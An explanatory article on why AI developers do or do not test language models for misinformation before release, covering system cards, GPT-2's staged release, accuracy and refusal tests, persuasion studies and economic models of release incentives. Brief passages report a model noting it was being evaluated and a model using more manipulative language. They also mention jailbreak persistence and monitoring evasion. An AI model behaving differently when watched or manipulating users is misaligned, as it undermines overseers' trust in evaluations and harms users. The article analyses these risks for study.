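# Why AI developers do or do not test language models for misinformation before release

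## Misinformation risk and the decision to release a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It produces fluent text whether or not that text is true. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on enormous collections of writing, then sell access to them through a chatbot or a connection that other businesses build into their own products.

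Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Developers can do pre-release testing to measure how readily a model produces either one before the public can use it. Such testing takes money and time, and many of the people it protects never pay the developer. Whether a company tests a model, and whether it acts on the results, depends a good deal on how much false output or a delay would cost it and on what the law requires.

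### Three kinds of misinformation risk

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state something false as if it were fact. For example, a chatbot might give a bakery owner a made-up deadline for filing a sales-tax return, and the owner might have to pay a late fee. The owner is a customer in the broad sense of someone who uses the model, either directly or through a business that pays the developer. Customers who lose money this way can complain or switch to another product. But a hallucination can also harm someone who has never used the model, such as a flour supplier if the chatbot falsely tells the baker that the supplier was convicted of fraud.

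A model can also repeat a false claim that was already in circulation. For example, a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and the model, which learned from text containing that claim, answers yes. The harm spreads from the parent, who is a customer, to people who are not, first the child and then classmates who catch measles. The parent is also less likely than the baker to complain, because there is no late fee to reveal the error and the answer matches what the parent has already heard.

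The remaining risk is that a person uses the model to deceive others. For example, a local campaigner might ask for three hundred posts in the voices of different residents, all falsely saying that the polling station on Mill Road has closed. As a customer, the campaigner is satisfied because he gets what he asked for, but the posts harm voters who stay at home and have no dealings with the developer. On a larger scale, this becomes an influence operation, a coordinated, deceptive effort to shift public opinion or a political outcome.

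Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. The lost votes are almost entirely an externality, the baker's late fee mostly isn't, and the measles case falls somewhere in between. A developer pleases its own customers when it reduces invented answers, but it turns a customer away when it refuses the campaigner.

### From training to launch

Anthropic and OpenAI follow broadly the same steps to release a model. Both describe these steps in system cards, documents that report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Two examples from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

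The model first trains on a mixture of public internet text, other datasets and text that other models generated, and it can learn false claims in circulation at this stage. A second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

Internal tests begin before training ends. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training, then judges its level of risk from the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, because a refusal doesn't show how good the propaganda would have been. Anthropic tested whether that version could run an influence campaign and classed the result as inconclusive. Employees may also use a model well before the public does. For Astra, OpenAI introduced behaviour tests that the model had to pass before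 internal use, followed by a period of restricted internal use.

Outside organisations may also test a model, either after the developer's own tests or alongside them. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but also engaged outside evaluators, whose findings fed into the launch decision. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was one of Astra's outside testers and examined abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete the part of its work that involved the model acting as an agent. None of this testing concerned false claims. OpenAI reported its own test for hallucinations.

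Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written rules on severe risks, staff compile test results into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It sends its recommendations to the company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue and make the final decision on release. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from early 2025, says that a board committee acts as a check on them by overseeing major releases, and can delay one until safety concerns are settled.

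Misinformation plays little part in this procedure. The thresholds cover biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in the same April 2025 version, reasoning that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. A model could therefore do badly on a test of factual accuracy without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

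Developers publish the system card at launch and sometimes correct it later. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22, OpenAI revised the model's published scores on a test of health answers after finding that it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. Anyone who used the scores to choose the model for medical questions during those nineteen days relied on the wrong figures.

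In post-release monitoring, the developer watches how people use the model and corrects or restricts it where necessary. OpenAI's methods include automated classifiers, human review and investigations of suspicious accounts.

### Checking an answer, testing a model, monitoring its use

Verification, testing and monitoring can't replace one another, though people sometimes talk as if they could. In the case of the baker's tax deadline, verification means that the baker looks up the date on the tax office's website, which settles that one answer. Pre-release testing means that the developer gives the model a few thousand tax questions with known answers and counts the errors. The error rate helps the developer decide whether to release the model, but it can't show whether the baker's date is right. Monitoring means that the developer notices after launch that many users are reporting wrong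 deadlines and fixes the problem, by which time some of them have paid late fees.

Developers can also use monitoring results to build the next round of tests. For Astra's hallucination test, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, removed identifying details, and measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures. OpenAI cautions that the cases are deliberately hard, so the error rates are well above those in ordinary use. Users also flag only the errors they notice, and the parent who already half-believed the claim about vaccines had no reason to flag anything. A test built from user complaints is therefore probably better at catching invented facts than popular falsehoods.

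Developers disagree about how much pre-release testing can do about deliberate deception. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, covers influence operations under the heading of harmful manipulation, which generally means exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that harm them. OpenAI holds that many of these risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand.

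There is a reasonable case for monitoring how people use a model. A single request for a post about a closed polling station looks like any other request for a post, so only someone watching the account would notice three hundred of them. Monitoring has also caught misuse. In 2024 OpenAI published a series of reports on state-linked and covert operations that had misused its models, including an Iranian one. Those reports cover only the operations the company caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

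One argument against relying on monitoring is that it finds the campaigner only after voters have begun reading the posts. Monitoring also requires the developer to run the model on its own computers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the developer cannot see how people use the model or recall it. Testing for deception before release is possible, since Anthropic attempted it, although the result was hard to interpret. A company in a hurry may still prefer monitoring because it never delays a launch.

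### GPT-2, 2019

The best-documented case of a developer withholding a language model largely over concerns about machine-written deception is OpenAI's GPT-2, announced on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. Citing concerns about malicious use, OpenAI withheld it and released a much smaller version instead.

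OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was unusual at a time when AI researchers generally shared their models, and many of them disliked it. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it back for publicity.

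OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. According to MIT Technology Review, the company changed its stance from withholding the model to a "staged release" only in May. The last column of the table gives the credibility scores that OpenAI later reported for the three larger sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
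| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), first issued in August and revised in November, OpenAI explained that releasing a small model first leaves time to study risks and benefits before releasing the next one. OpenAI also let four research institutions analyse the full model before its release. Cornell University studied how susceptible readers were to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

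Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell work. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. The relevant gap is eleven percentage points, since a fair number of readers distrusted the real articles too. To imitate how a disinformation team would work, a person generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically picked some to show to readers. The 72% therefore measures a person and a model together, which seems appropriate if the worry is propaganda. It measures only credibility, and readers who find an article believable may not change their minds because of it or pass it on.

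OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but in November it released the full model and gave the newer Cornell scores as one reason. The credibility score had risen by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million-parameter model, but by only 0.19 from there to the full model. OpenAI thought such a small increase made release easier to justify.

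This argument is sound for the final release, but it depends on the earlier ones. The full model added little danger in November because the 774-million-parameter version was already public. Measured against the version released in May, the gain was 0.84 points, which OpenAI called significant. A developer that releases a model in stages, and asks at each stage only how much worse the next version is, can add a lot of risk overall even if each increase looks small.

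Another of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. This observation was of limited value because people ran their downloaded copies on their own machines, where OpenAI could not watch them, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The Middlebury researchers had also shown that misuse was feasible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

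Withholding GPT-2 also became less effective over time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times the size. The company Hugging Face and the researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, also kept their largest versions private. But by November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI observed that a determined group could build its own model.

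Finally, OpenAI hoped that publishing the full model would help researchers recognise its output. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written, a detector that misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts catches 9,500 of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 990. OpenAI released the detector along with the model, knowing that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

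The main difference in release practice in 2026 is that leading developers restrict who can use a model's riskier abilities instead of publishing ever larger versions for download. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which has tighter safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, which is for users it has vetted.

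## What a misinformation test measures and what it costs

Developers test models for misinformation in four main ways. They count factual errors, check whether the model refuses requests to deceive people, measure how much it could help a propagandist with its safeguards removed, and run experiments to see whether it changes people's minds. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a model that never helps a campaigner write false posts may still give a baker the wrong tax deadline.

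### Counting factual errors

The clearest description of an accuracy test is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI used three sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and another contains user-flagged conversations like those in Astra's test. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

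Each model answers the prompts, and a separate AI model with web access looks for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. On all three sets of prompts, Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday ChatGPT model it was replacing. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

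The share of a model's claims that are wrong can be much lower than the share of its answers that contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has about a 33% chance. The share of wrong claims matters more to someone who needs a single date, while the share of flawed answers matters more to someone who copies a whole answer into a leaflet.

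The size of an improvement also depends on which older model is used for comparison. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had compared the original version of Sol with GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged. Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors, though it was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. A customer moving from GPT-5.5 who read only the August figures might expect a bigger improvement than they would get.

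A model's score also depends on how long it reasons before it answers. In September, OpenAI ran the same kind of test on GPT-6 Astra and found that its advantage over Sol was especially large at settings that allow very little reasoning. In August, OpenAI had run its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that is how most people use ChatGPT. A developer could make a model look more accurate by testing it at a slow, expensive setting that few customers choose.

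A model may also make fewer errors because it writes less. OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September and reported that both made substantially fewer factual errors than their predecessors. But both did worse on the standard version of HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions on whether they cover the points a good answer should. Sol fell by 3.8 points to 53.2 out of 100, and Luna by 1.3 points to 54.5. Sol's answers were about 45% shorter and Luna's about 35% shorter, and OpenAI linked the lower scores to the details they left out. Both models matched or beat their predecessors on a version of the test for clinicians. If the models also gave shorter answers in the accuracy test, some of the improvement there may have come from making fewer claims.

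These accuracy tests have other weaknesses. The grading model can make mistakes, and is probably most likely to miss a falsehood that many websites repeat, such as the claim about measles vaccines. Tests built from flagged conversations can also overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model gets a tax question wrong one time in five, and a user flags one of those wrong answers. The old model would usually get the question right on a second try, so a new model that gets it right hasn't necessarily improved. OpenAI reduces this problem by comparing old and new models on the same conversations.

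All of these prompts are deliberately hard, but OpenAI has another method that comes closer to measuring ordinary use. In July it took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had Sol write a new one. It left out conversations that included images and those of users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. An automated system then labelled the new answers for bad behaviour, including fabricating facts and hiding uncertainty.

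To check this method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers, then compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. For the group of behaviours that includes fabrication, the two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7, which is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. OpenAI described Sol's rate of fabricated facts as very low but warned that its automated judge was less precise for this category. The category also excludes popular myths that a model repeats.

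### Requests that the model should refuse

OpenAI publishes much less about people who use its models to deceive others. The Astra system card has no section on elections, persuasion or influence operations. In July OpenAI reported how its models handled eight kinds of prohibited content, including hate, extremism and self-harm but not election misinformation. The company may run such tests without publishing the results.

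Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a set of 600 prompts based on how people talk to its Claude models about elections. Half are harmful requests, such as attempts to get Claude to write election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material. The model should decline the harmful requests and comply with the legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score 50%, whereas it would get a perfect score if the test included only harmful requests.

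Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600. The perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million harmful requests. A model that went along with one harmful request in 100 would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in the test, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

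A real propagandist is also unlikely to give up after one refusal, so Anthropic simulates longer conversations that follow the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time, both noticeably worse than on the single prompts.

They look even worse for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt were independent, a person who made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one inappropriate response from Opus 4.7 and a 65% chance with Sonnet 4.6. The true chances could be lower, because a model that resists one approach will probably resist similar ones, or higher, because people learn from failed attempts. OpenAI accounts for persistence when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When an attacker has ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe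 help in any of them. A similar score for influence operations would be more informative than an average.

Anthropic's percentages don't show how much damage the failures would do. An inappropriate response might be a finished set of fake posts or a few vague suggestions. Anthropic adds monitoring and standing instructions once a model is in use, which should stop some of the attempts that succeeded in testing.

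A more basic limitation is that these tests measure whether a model follows the developer's rules, which depends on the model recognising harmful requests. The campaigner could tell the model that the Mill Road polling station has closed and ask for a notice to inform residents. Such notices are normally useful, and the model may have no way to know that this one is false.

Anthropic ran two other election tests that don't check whether answers are true. In one, it asked over 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each worded three ways, to see whether Claude would search the web for current information. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching makes a correct answer about a filing deadline more likely, but the model can still find an outdated page or misread the right one. The other test measures political balance, and a balanced answer can still contain factual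 errors. A model loses marks if, for instance, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%.

### What a model can do without safeguards

Safeguards sometimes fail, so Anthropic also tests what its models could do without them. Before launching Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without a person prompting it. It ran the test with and without safeguards.

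With safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Of the models tested without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that both would still need substantial human direction to run a real campaign.

The results with safeguards better indicate what an ordinary customer could get from the model. The results without them matter if someone gets around the safeguards or steals the model. They also give some indication of the risk from open-weight models of similar ability, because anyone who downloads one may be able to remove its refusals.

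The comparison between models is also useful because it suggests newer models were getting better at this. Anthropic's later test of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive, so it's unclear whether the improvement continued.

It is hard to judge how dangerous a model is from the share of tasks it completes. A model might finish most of the routine work in a campaign but fail at the one step the campaign needs to succeed. It might also complete every task and persuade nobody, because the tasks don't require convincing a real audience. The test also doesn't show how much the model adds to what a propagandist could already do with hired writers or an older model.

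The test could also underestimate a model. OpenAI treats its own capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or more time could bring out abilities that the testers missed. Similarly, a weak result in an influence-operation test may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI gave an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, three days to check Astra for deception and sabotage. At one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo was not testing for misinformation, but a simulated influence operation could have the same weakness, because a model that detects the simulation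 might refuse a task it would carry out for a real customer.

### Whether a model changes people's minds

To find out whether a model can influence people, developers need to test it on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the more detailed published examples of such a test. Google's safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's main framework does not.

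Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a position on some topic. Then 421 of them talked to a chatbot, and the other 189 read flashcards for comparison. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of a particular position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The flashcards presented common arguments for or against the position. Afterward, the researchers measured everyone's opinion again and checked whether people were willing to sign a related petition or donate to a related cause.

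Google DeepMind included a flashcard comparison group because people may change their minds after seeing any argument. Without this group, it might have credited the chatbot with changes that a few written arguments would have caused anyway. Flashcards are a fairly weak comparison, though, because a chatbot that beats them may still be less persuasive than a skilled human campaigner.

The researchers expressed the difference between the groups as an odds ratio. Suppose 40 out of 100 people sign a petition after talking to the chatbot, and 25 out of 100 sign after reading the flashcards. The odds of signing are 40 to 60 in the chatbot group and 25 to 75 in the flashcard group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. People in the chatbot group were only 1.6 times as likely to sign (40% compared with 25%), even though their odds of signing were twice as high. A ratio of 1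 would mean the chatbot did no better than the flashcards.

Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, and the difference was statistically significant. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were not close to the company's alert threshold, a warning level below the point at which it considers a model dangerous.

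A study of this size can easily miss a modest effect. If about half the people in each group sign a petition, the difference between groups of 421 and 189 has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be somewhat more persuasive than its predecessor without the difference showing up clearly in the results. A three-point shift, which would be hard to detect in this experiment, could decide a close election.

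Google DeepMind also measured how often the models tried to manipulate people, partly by having them talk to a chatbot that played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was told only to help the user make a decision. The company found no evidence that this made the model more effective, but the study could have missed a small effect, so the result doesn't show that the increase is harmless.

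Outside testers instead examined how Gemini 3 Pro responds to malicious users. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and Google DeepMind reported that few of the answers were overtly harmful. But the testers used an earlier version of the model, which Google DeepMind considered acceptable because the final version was not materially more capable. That argument works better for a test of ability than for a test of refusals, because late changes in training can affect which requests a model declines without making it more capable. The human study did include the final version.

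In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a much larger set of experiments. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a chatbot explicitly told to manipulate them, or a chatbot that tried to steer them without being told to manipulate them. Some participants made simulated investment decisions, and others chose between dietary supplements.

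The chatbots were least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A developer that finds a model has little effect on supplement choices therefore can't assume it would have little effect on investors or voters. The developer needs a separate study for each subject, which makes testing much more expensive.

King cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A study could overstate a chatbot's influence because participants have to pay attention to a chatbot they might ignore at home. It could also understate that influence, since someone who has relied on a chatbot for months may trust it more than a participant who has just started using it. Measuring opinions straight after a conversation also doesn't show whether any change lasts until election day.

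Ethics limits how realistic these studies can be. Researchers can't mislead real voters about a real election to see how many stay at home. Google DeepMind tells participants afterwards what the study was about, and King reports that the company is still working out how to ethically study deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more open to influence.

These experiments also provide little evidence about simple false information. A voter who reads that the Mill Road polling station has closed doesn't need to change any opinion to stay at home, so a chatbot could score poorly on persuasion and still write an effective false notice.

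### Time, people and computing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't give the cost of any of these misinformation tests. The closest published figures are for jailbreak testing. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, measured in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. If an hour costs one to two dollars, the search would cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. For Astra, OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of biological and cybersecurity safeguards, not counting the computing time for the models that carried out the attacks.

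Most misinformation tests probably need far less computing. If a model writes 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in response to each of Anthropic's 600 election prompts, and a million tokens cost $25, the answers would cost $15 in total. Staff time to write the prompts and check the grading would cost much more. At ten minutes each, writing the prompts would take 100 hours.

Human studies have to pay participants as well as staff. If each of Google DeepMind's 610 participants spent half an hour on the study and earned £10 an hour, the payments would come to about £3,000. At the same rate, 10,000 participants would cost £50,000. Neither amount is large for a company that trains leading AI models, so the delay is probably a bigger deterrent than the payments.

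The sizes in the table are published. The other columns are rough estimates based on how each test works.

| Test | Published size | People needed | Computing | Time to test a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Three sets of prompts | Staff to choose prompts and check the grader | Low to moderate | Hours to days |
| Election requests | 600 prompts | Policy staff | Very low | Hours |
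| Influence operation without safeguards | – | Specialists to design tasks and review results | Moderate | Days to weeks |
| Human study | 610 participants; later, over 10,000 across nine studies | Participants, researchers and an ethics committee | Low | Weeks |

A developer can reuse a set of prompts, so most of the cost comes with the first test. But prompts become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced harder tests for prohibited content because its models had come close to the maximum score on the old ones. Anthropic's 600 election prompts may soon become less useful too, because Opus 4.7 scored 100% on them.

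Human studies are harder to repeat. A developer can reuse the questions and flashcards, and Google DeepMind has released its materials for others to use, but each new model needs new conversations with new participants. The developer can save time by studying an earlier version while training continues, but the final version may behave differently. If it finds a problem and retrains the model, it can rerun the 600 election prompts overnight, but repeating the human study could delay the launch by weeks.

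## Why a developer gains less from testing than the public does

An externality can be a benefit as well as a harm. If a developer spends a week stopping its model from writing false notices about polling stations, the voters near Mill Road benefit without paying anything, while the developer pays for the work and launches a week later. The argument that developers test too little goes like this:

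1. Testing a model before release reduces the harm it does.
2. The developer pays for the tests and loses sales while the launch waits.
3. The developer bears only part of the harm that the tests would prevent.
4. The developer therefore stops testing sooner than would be best for everyone.

Testing reduces harm only if the developer acts on the results. A developer that finds its model repeating a false claim about measles vaccines can retrain it. If the developer instead publishes the error rate in a system card and launches on schedule, the test protects only people who read the card. Testing also can't prevent some harms. For example, it can't give a model the information it needs to tell whether a polling station on Mill Road has closed.

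Most of the cost of testing comes from delaying the release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But a test that finishes before training ends does not delay the release, so the developer loses no sales. Anthropic, for example, tests snapshots of a model during training.

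The developer's share of the harm varies a lot. According to the same report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The measles case is all three, because a classmate may fall ill two years after the parent asked the question, and nobody is likely to connect the illness to a chatbot. The baker with the late fee, by contrast, knows what went wrong and can cancel a subscription or even sue.

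### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the developer's share of the harm matters. Suppose a model would do $100 million of harm (H) if the developer released it without testing. Each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining harm, so the harm after w weeks is H × e^(-kw), with k = 0.5. Each week also costs the developer $5 million (c), and the developer bears a share s of the harm.

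The developer wants to minimise its own total cost, which is sH × e^(-kw) + cw. It should keep testing until testing a little longer would save it no more than the extra wait would cost. That happens when skH × e^(-kw) = c, which gives w = (1/k) ln(skH/c). If the result is negative, the developer does best not to test at all.

| Developer's share of the harm | Weeks of testing | Harm after release | Harm plus cost of testing |
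|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | $10 million | $33 million |
| 20% | 1.4 | $50 million | $57 million |
| 10% | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |

A developer that bears 10% of the harm doesn't test for even a week, because the first week would cost $5 million and save it only about $4 million. If a week of testing cost $2.5 million, the same developer would test for 1.4 weeks.

The developer's estimate of the harm, H, matters as much as the share it bears, s, because the formula multiplies the two. A developer that bears all of the harm but expects it to be only $20 million also tests for 1.4 weeks.

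So far the example leaves out what the public loses by waiting. Suppose each week of delay also costs the public $5 million in benefits from the new model. The best length of testing for everyone then falls from 4.6 weeks to 3.2. If the public loses $20 million a week, it falls to 1.4 weeks, the same length a developer bearing 20% of the harm would choose. If the public loses more than that, this developer tests for too long.

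In this example, a developer therefore tests too little only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the losses from delay. That condition is easily met for the fake posts about Mill Road, where the developer bears almost none of the harm, but it is less certain for the baker's tax deadline.

Delaying a release can even increase misinformation. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than the everyday ChatGPT model it replaced, so each extra week of testing would have left people using the less accurate model for another week. But customers who wait for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement, which may be small.

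### Economic models of release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the most detailed economic treatment of this choice. In its model, a single developer sells an AI system to households over two periods. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or beta test it with a limited group of users and then decide whether to release it more widely.

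Households pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer has a reason to care about harm to its customers. Harm to everyone else doesn't affect the price, so the developer takes that harm into account only as far as it suffers too. The economists consider a developer that suffers no harm and one that suffers as much as a single household.

Suppose there are 1,000 households, and each user gains $10 from the system after allowing for any harm to themselves. A planner who counts everyone's losses would release it immediately only if each extra user did less than about one cent of expected harm to each household. A developer that suffers only as much as one household would release it immediately if that harm were below $10, a limit about 1,000 times higher. The real gap is probably smaller, because a company can lose far more than one household does if it is sued or gets bad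 press.

In their model, Guerreiro and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that the developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. If everyone agreed about the risks, charging developers for all the harm they cause would lead them to test the right amount. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it still releases too soon.

The conflict remains after beta testing because the developer and the planner can disagree about what to do with the results. They make the same decision when the expected harm is very low or very high. When it is in between, the developer releases a system that the planner would withdraw.

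*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that use AI and suffer data breaches. Outsiders lose e times as much as the company does, so the company bears only 1/(1 + e) of the total loss, or 20% if e is 4, and uses more AI than is best for society. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight systems. A developer may publish one too readily because doing so undercuts a competitor's product or sets a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. But a developer can also restrict a system too much, because restriction protects its subscription revenue and lets it collect data on users.

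Developers sometimes hold a model back voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of a Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) offers a game-theoretic explanation. A limited release gives defenders the newest model while attackers still have the previous one, so defenders can start protecting their systems first. In the simulations, defenders did better with a limited release than with an immediate public release across the range of costs examined.

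That reasoning works well for cybersecurity, where a company with early access can repair its own software. Misinformation offers fewer such opportunities. Early access might help a social network improve its detection of machine-written posts, but nobody can remove voters' susceptibility to false claims in advance. Project Glasswing is therefore only weak evidence that a developer would hold a model back because of its possible effect on an election.

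### Sell first, fix later

Software companies faced a similar choice long before chatbots. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003; later journal version 2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled a company that can either remove bugs before launch or release early and fix them later with patches.

A software patch costs about the same to write however many people install it, whereas a carmaker that recalls a million cars has to repair every one. A $1 million patch costs $10 per customer if there are 100,000 customers, but only $1 if there are a million. Software companies therefore have an incentive to release a product with more bugs, build a large market and fix the bugs afterward. The more a company invests in patching, the earlier it can launch.

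This model does not always support the argument that companies release too early. According to the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Something like this can happen in the worked example above, because customers gain from having the product sooner and the company may not capture all of that gain. A company facing a competitor may launch earlier than a monopolist would.

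The comparison between ordinary software and language models also has limits. A software bug mostly affects people who use the software, and a patch stops it from affecting them again. Misinformation from a chatbot can also harm people who never used it, such as a child who catches measles from an unvaccinated classmate. Correcting the chatbot afterward does not undo that infection or recover the vote of someone who stayed home because of a false answer.

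Even so, some AI leaders favour releasing products and learning from the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview about AI risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". He had just mentioned cybersecurity, biology and risks that are hard to imagine in advance. His argument is most convincing for the last group, because a developer can't write a test for a problem that nobody has thought of. It is less convincing for false polling notices, which are easy to foresee.

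Monitoring can replace some testing if the developer finds the problem quickly, can still change the model, and can act before the harm becomes serious or permanent. An invented tax deadline may meet these conditions if users complain a month before the real one. The vaccine claim probably doesn't, because users who believe it won't complain. False notices about polling stations don't meet them either, because the developer may have only a day or two to act before people vote.

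Monitoring can also reduce testing without making the public any safer. Suppose that in the worked example, monitoring prevents half of the harm after release, so that H falls to $50 million. If delay costs the public nothing, the best length of testing for everyone combined is 3.2 weeks, but a developer that bears 20% of the harm now has no reason to test. The public suffers $50 million of harm, the same as when this developer tested for 1.4 weeks and didn't monitor. The only gain is that the model arrives 1.4 weeks sooner.

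A company that hosts software for its customers has somewhat more reason to care about defects than one that gives them a copy. According to *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 study of hosted software, the hosting company bears a larger share of the costs that defects cause. ChatGPT and Claude are hosted, unlike an open-weight model that someone downloads.

Developers can do little to fix an open-weight model after release, because they can't recall it and usually can't see how people use it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can also pass copies on even if the developer objects. Operators of websites that host open models know which ones they are running and could help with monitoring, but they can't see what someone does on a home computer.

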